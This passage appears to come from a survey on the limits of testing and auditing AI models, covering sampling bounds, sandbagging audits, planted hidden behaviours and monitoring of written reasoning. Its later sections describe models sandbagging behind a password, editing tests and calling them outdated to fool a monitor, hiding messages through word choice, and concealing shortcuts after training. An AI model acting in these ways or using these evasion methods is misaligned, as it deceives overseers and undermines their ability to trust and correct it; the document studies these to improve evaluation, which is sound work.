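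Estimating an average mainly requires overlap, meaning that the tests include every kind of input that occurs in use. Suppose a company's customers send billing questions and technical questions. Group A sends 80% billing and 20% technical, and group B sends the reverse. The company tests an equal number of each and finds error rates of 5% for billing and 15% for technical questions. Reweighting these results gives an error rate of $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 7\%$ for group A and 13% for group B. The same results could be reweighted for groups with other mixes of the two.

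The cost depends on how far each group's mix is from the test mix. If $p(z)$ is the share of request $z$ in a group and $q(z)$ its share in the tests, the distance is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2,$$

which is 0.36 for both groups here. Let $V$ be the largest such distance for any group, under the best choice of test mix. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to

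$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(K/\eta)}{a^2}$$

is enough to estimate the error rates of all $K$ groups to within $a$, except with probability $\eta$. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm. Without overlap, the number of tests can have to grow in proportion to $K$, because each group must then be tested separately. A group whose requests never appear in the tests makes the distance infinite.

This result holds for any model, however irregular, but the tester must know how common each kind of request is in each group. The tester in the earlier example with the customer's header did not know this.

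Guarantees are another matter. To claim that a model adds correctly every time, a tester has to rule out failures on single inputs. Wu and colleagues consider a system with an $n$-bit input that either fails or works on each one, and a tester who wants to know the number of failing inputs to within $M$. If the number of tests $T$ satisfies

$$T(2M+1) \leq 2^{n-2},$$

no method can do this with a success rate of two-thirds for every system of moderate size.

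The proof again compares a system that never fails with one that fails on a run of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs starting at a random place. For $n = 40$ there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. With $M = 1{,}000$, 137 million tests have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting any of the 2,001 failing inputs. If they all miss, the two systems give the same test results, and no single estimate of the number of failing inputs is within 1,000 of both 0 and 2,001.

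Limiting the size of the system does not help, because the faulty system can be simple: a small circuit is enough to check whether a number lies in a given range. The tester may run more tests than the number of bits needed to describe the system and still miss the fault.

The conclusion changes if the tester knows more about what the system could be. Suppose the tester knows that it computes a parity function, which picks some of the input bits and outputs whether the number of 1s among them is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the system computes the wrong one, the chance that 20 random tests all miss the error is less than one in a million. The rank condition from networks also applies here. In arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$, a parity function is a sum of the chosen bits, so $n$ linearly independent inputs determine it completely.

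### Assumptions that make tests informative

Most of the negative results above are worst-case results, which show that a well-hidden fault can exist but not that trained models usually have one. Defenders of testing can reply that real faults tend to have some structure, and that a tester who states the expected structure can draw conclusions about untested inputs.

Smoothness is one such assumption. If the output can change by at most $K$ for each unit of change in the input, each test also bounds the output at nearby inputs. For a single input between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced tests can put every point within 0.05 of a test, so the output anywhere is within $0.05K$ of a measured value. This would expose a fault like the unit that switches on at 100, provided the tests extend beyond 100. But an equally fine grid over 20 inputs needs $10^{20}$ tests. Smoothness is also harder to assume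 for text, because changing one word can correctly change the whole answer.

Testers can also assume that a particular pair of feature values triggers the fault. If prompts in the earlier example have 50 ten-valued features, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts but only 122,500 possible pairs of values. About 1,500 random tests have a 95% chance of including every pair at least once. Locating arrays also rely on limiting the form of the trigger. This assumption makes the list of possible triggers finite and known, like a list of network links, but the tests may miss a fault that needs three values.

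Guided search raises $\varepsilon$. If a search method makes the trigger 1,000 times more likely in each test, testers need 300 tests instead of 300,000. They can concentrate on prompts that resemble past failures, or keep altering a prompt in whichever direction makes the answers slightly worse. The second method works only if inputs close to the trigger show partial signs of the fault. Many accidental faults probably produce such signs, but a signature check is designed to produce none.

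Realistic tests address the gap between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the tests are a random sample of actual requests, the two shares are equal, and the fault that affects 1% of requests takes 299 tests to find with 95% probability instead of 300,000. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests of AI agents realistic by placing four models in a simulated research assistant's job inside an AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case, and none of the models could reliably tell the simulated records from real ones.

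That makes the result more informative than the same result from an obvious test. But it applies only to research work of the kind simulated, and two of the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment scenarios when prompted. Past requests also cannot contain a trigger that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's date or an unreleased product.

Testing one version of a model reveals little about the next unless the tester also assumes something about the update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proves that black-box tests of a fixed model cannot guarantee that it will stay aligned after further training. This is because models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training step, as the two versions of a single ReLU unit illustrated. A developer can address this particular problem by testing again after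 each update.

Finally, the operator can keep checking after release, when real requests contain triggers at their true rate and there is no gap between test and deployment. Suppose the operator reviews 10% of answers at random and recognizes 80% of the bad ones it reviews. Each bad answer then has an 8% chance of being caught, so on average the operator catches the first one after 12.5 bad answers, however rare the trigger is. This may be acceptable for a coding error or a rude reply, but if an action cannot be undone, such as an attack on someone else's software, the operator would have to review every action before it takes effect.

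Review also works only if the reviewer recognizes the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in a separate incident with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning gave false justifications for its actions. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If the share of bad answers that reviewers recognize fell from 80% to 8%, the operator in the example would catch the first one only after 125 bad answers.

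## What access to a model's internals adds

A black-box tester has only one monitor, the interface that returns the model's answers. Developers can also read the model's weights, its activations (the numbers its units compute while processing an input) and often its written reasoning. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes the levels between black-box and full, or white-box, access to general-purpose AI (GPAI). Grey-box testers receive some internal values, such as activations or token probabilities. Testers with "de facto white-box" access can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights.

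Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Tlaie and Farrell add that a model's inner workings could reveal harmful capabilities regardless of deployment setting. Outside auditors still mostly work with inputs and outputs, partly because deeper access creates a risk of model theft.

An extra monitor inside a network is useful only if it separates states that the existing measurements cannot distinguish. The same is true of access to a model's activations, weights and written reasoning.

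### Why a test cannot show that an ability is missing

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, treats both the tester and the model as observers with limited resolution. Each observer sorts inputs into a set of cells, called its partition, and cannot distinguish inputs in the same cell. A model therefore gives the same reply to every input in a cell of its partition.

A smaller version of Mahran's example has four worked solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer of 3 or 8. The evaluator checks only the answer, so it groups the solutions into two cells, one for each answer. It sends the model a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that solution, which here is any solution with the same answer.

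| Model | Reply to valid 3 | Reply to flawed 3 | Reply to valid 8 | Reply to flawed 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes all four, but hides it | valid 3 | valid 3 | valid 8 | valid 8 |
| Distinguishes only the answers | valid 3 | valid 3 | valid 8 | valid 8 |
| Misreads 8 as 3 | valid 3 | flawed 3 | valid 3 | flawed 3 |

The first two models pass every time with identical replies, so they are observationally equivalent. Passing shows that a model can distinguish 3 from 8, but not whether it can distinguish valid from flawed reasoning. The third model must fail because it gives the same reply to a 3 and an 8.

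Failing a test doesn't prove inability either, because a model that reads an 8 correctly can still answer 3. To conclude that a model can't make a distinction, the tester must assume that it is cooperating. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would be worse, because in this example it would flag the third model, which is honest but weak, and miss the first, which is hiding something.

Mahran also proves that if a model exactly reproduces the behaviour of a weaker one, no one can distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Harder questions don't help if the model still imitates the weaker one when answering them.

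These results show that such imitation is possible, not that any real model does it, and it would require information about how the weaker model behaves. They also concern the ability to distinguish inputs, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. A program that copies its input passes this test without being able to solve anything. To detect a model that cannot tell two inputs apart, a tester has to try both. If such a model replies at random, its probability of passing on both is at most one in four, and trying each input five times reduces that to less than one in 1,000.

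### When an extra observer helps

Suppose the evaluator adds an observer that checks only the reasoning. Neither observer alone can distinguish all four solutions, but together they can. In general, adding an observer lets the group distinguish more if and only if the new observer can distinguish two inputs that no existing observer can. A second observer that checks only answers would therefore add nothing. $k$-identifiability likewise requires that, for any two fault sets, at least one probe gives different results.

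With both observers in place, a model that passes must be able to distinguish valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. If the model that was hiding this ability keeps giving the same replies, it now fails on the two flawed solutions, but so does the model that never had the ability. The evaluator therefore still cannot tell whether a failing model is hiding the ability or lacks it.

A tool that reads a model's activations can give the same reading for different activations. For example, a tool that reports only the sum of two activations cannot determine either one, just as a probe that crosses two links in series cannot separate their effects. Different readings for two inputs prove that the model represents them differently, but identical readings don't prove that it represents them the same way, because the tool may have discarded the difference. Failing to find a dangerous concept in the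 activations is therefore evidence of its absence only to the extent that the tool would have detected it if it were there.

Testers with access to the weights can change the model as well as read it. Mahran's impossibility result doesn't cover such changes because it concerns a fixed model. Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of language models. More noise normally lowers an honest model's scores. But for models given a system instruction to underperform, noise significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran suggests that the noise disrupts the response to the instruction before it damages the ability. On a task that requires more layers of processing, the ability might break first, and the scores would rise less or not at all.

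### Reading the trigger inside the model

If a fault has a rare trigger, a tester with access to activations could look for the internal state that the trigger produces. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a bound for this approach using an activation probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the trigger is present. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of requests with the trigger that the probe classifies correctly, and $\alpha_0$ the share of requests without the trigger that it classifies correctly. The probe's quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

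The theorem states that the tester can estimate the average harm per deployed request to within $a$, except with probability $\eta$, by collecting

$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2 a^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

deployed requests and the same number of test requests. The trigger's share of the tests doesn't appear in this formula, so internal access seems to remove the main obstacle to black-box testing.

However, this tester can also sample requests from deployment, which Srivastava's black-box testers cannot do. Those samples are enough by themselves. Someone who records the harm in each one can simply average the results, and the standard inequality behind the theorem shows that

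$$m \geq \frac{1}{2a^2}\ln\frac{2}{\eta}$$

requests are then enough. For an error of at most 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 requests. If the classifier fires on 90% of trigger requests and stays silent on 95% of the others, the theorem asks for about 1.4 million requests of each kind.

The proof also contains an error in the step that corrects the harm estimates for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose 1% of requests contain the trigger, both in tests and in deployment, and each of these causes harm of 1 while other requests cause none. Even with unlimited data, the paper's formulas give an average harm of about −0.015 instead of 0.01, so the theorem doesn't hold for the estimator it describes.

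The classifier could still reduce the number of requests that need review. In this example it fires on 5.85% of requests, and about 15% of those contain the trigger, compared with 1% of all requests. Reviewing 18 flagged requests gives a 95% chance of finding a trigger, the same as reviewing 299 random ones. The operator must still run the classifier on about 300 requests to collect those 18. Building the classifier and measuring its accuracy also normally requires examples of the trigger state, which nobody has for an unknown fault.

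### An audit with innocent models

Researchers compare auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. The test did not include models without a planted fault that were built to look suspicious, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

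*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a "password". It also prepared three innocent models that performed normally, and taught two of them odd habits that might attract suspicion. The auditors did not know which models were sandbagging. They had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, vary the prompts and read activations, then another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models.

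The table lists the auditors' confidence that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if that confidence was at least 90% for a model that was sandbagging, or at most 50% for one that was not.

| Model | What the red team did | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
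| Baobab | Made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Made it sometimes switch languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Added layers that do nothing to a small model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the thresholds for winning.

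Cedar was close to Mahran's case of exact imitation. The red team had trained it to match the token probabilities of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Changing the prompt raised Cedar's scores less than it raised Yew's, even though Yew was not sandbagging. In an earlier trial with simpler models, black-box methods had detected one of two sandbagging models without a false alarm.

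The auditors trained classifiers to tell a model's activations during true statements from those during false ones. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the double negatives that the red team had taught Baobab and Oak also raised their scores. Maple's scores looked high too, but would not have with a larger and more varied sample of ordinary conversations for comparison. The classifiers were useful as an extra monitor, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them, so the verdict did not change.

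Fine-tuning was more convincing. Training Cedar on one correct solution to a task raised its scores by about as much as it had been underperforming. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the auditors had run out of time before they could try it.

But models that aren't sandbagging can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and so did a trusted reference model on a reasoning test. A developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability can accept these gains without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training as a short-term precaution. They warn that sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to bypass than sandbagging a model initiates on its own.

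They also tried adding noise after the game, this time to activations. The results were ambiguous, and the method could produce false alarms. The clear pattern that Tice and colleagues found may therefore not hold for every sandbagging model.

### When black-box tools did better

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made audits easier to repeat by replacing human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The auditor could always chat with the version it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It investigated each version 16 times per tool.

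| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool uses | Behaviours found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Records of automated test conversations | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Answers that start with chosen words | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Messages the model writes in the user's place | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Continuations of plain text | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Altering activations to encourage honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

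For the three best tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. Without the second model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. They count as black-box because they use only outputs, but they require more control over the input format than a chat window gives.

How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours with documents that described them and others with example conversations. In the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools made little difference for models that had the weaker training but learned from conversations. With stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by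 3.5 to 3.8 points. Plain-text continuations found more than 80% of behaviours learned from documents, but no tool helped much with the hardest group, which combined example conversations with the stronger training.

Internal access can help reveal a behaviour without being necessary. For example, some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific laws. In the easiest group, ordinary chat revealed this in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, revealed it in eight, and a model trained to describe activations in words revealed it in 14. Starting the model's answers with chosen words, which requires no internal access, revealed it in 15.

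Part of the difficulty was interpreting the evidence. When a model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected results into its code, the sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor didn't guess the behaviour. Altering activations to encourage honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

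These success rates don't measure false alarms. The auditor made ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success even if the other nine were wrong. False alarms would matter to a company that had to investigate all ten guesses.

Black-box methods did well here and badly against Cedar partly because the planted faults were different. Flattery or a political bias appears in the model's text once the auditor finds the right subject, so varied prompts help. Cedar's ordinary answers resembled those of a weaker model, so asking more questions was less useful than reading activations or changing the model.

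### Several explanations for one visible network

Even complete access to a network's internals does not settle how to describe what the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network as an algorithm carried out by identifiable parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations are unique. The tests had access to every weight and activation, and used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

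One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks for a 1 followed by a 0, or a 0 followed by a 1.

A unit's activation can also be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If activations above 0 count as "true", the unit computes whether at least one input is 1. If only activations above 1 count, it computes whether both inputs are 1. An explanation of the whole network must also fit the other units, which rules out some of these interpretations.

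Méloux and colleagues found that many explanations of the same network passed their tests. Several different parts of the network each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. They also tested two candidate algorithms by replacing internal values with those from other inputs and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and each matched several places in the network.

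Collecting more data about the same network cannot settle which explanation is right, because the researchers already had all the data. A stricter definition of a good explanation might settle it, just as people reading an agent's log need to agree on what counts as the decisive error. Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting any explanation that makes correct predictions or lets someone control the behaviour. An auditor who only wants to switch off a fault could accept such an explanation, but should be wary of claims to have found the fault's one location.

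These were tiny networks computing logical functions, so the results don't show how often large language models have competing explanations. Researchers can't check every candidate explanation for a large model, so finding a good one doesn't rule out others.

### Training can spoil a monitor

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but the model controls what it writes, much as an attacker inside a network controls the probes that pass through its nodes. Mahran works out what a model could hide in this way. Suppose a coding agent must make a program pass its tests, and a monitor reads both the agent's reasoning and a log of changed files. The agent edits the tests instead of the program. If it writes that it changed only the program, the monitor can see from the log that this is false. But if it writes that the old tests were out of date, the monitor can't tell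 from the log whether the agent made an honest correction or cheated.

In general, the model can misrepresent a difference without detection only if no other source of information reveals it. This assumes that the monitor checks the sources against one another and that the model cannot affect the other sources. A log that the model cannot edit counts as an independent source, but a longer explanation from the model does not.

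A model could also hide messages in its choice of words. If a monitor treats "big" and "large" as equivalent, the choice between them can carry information without changing the monitor's records. Swapping words that the monitor does distinguish can also go undetected if both are equally common, because the totals stay the same, but this works only until the mix of requests changes.

Hiding something in written reasoning can interfere with the answer, because the same computation produces both. Mahran discusses an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) in which prompts told models to sandbag. A monitor that read the reasoning and the answer missed 2% to 6% of successful attempts when the prompts did not mention it. When the prompts mentioned the monitor and asked the models to hide what they were doing, it missed 16% to 36%. But most of the models then sandbagged successfully less often,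 perhaps because disguising the reasoning also changed their answers.

Training can make concealment more common even when nobody intends it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which the company penalized a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it discussed would therefore have overstated the improvement. Google cites this case to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

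Monitoring activations can fail for the same reason. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models to evade detectors that read their activations, and they barred the red team from doing this. The classifiers that correctly raised suspicion of Cedar might not have done so if the red team had been allowed to train against them.
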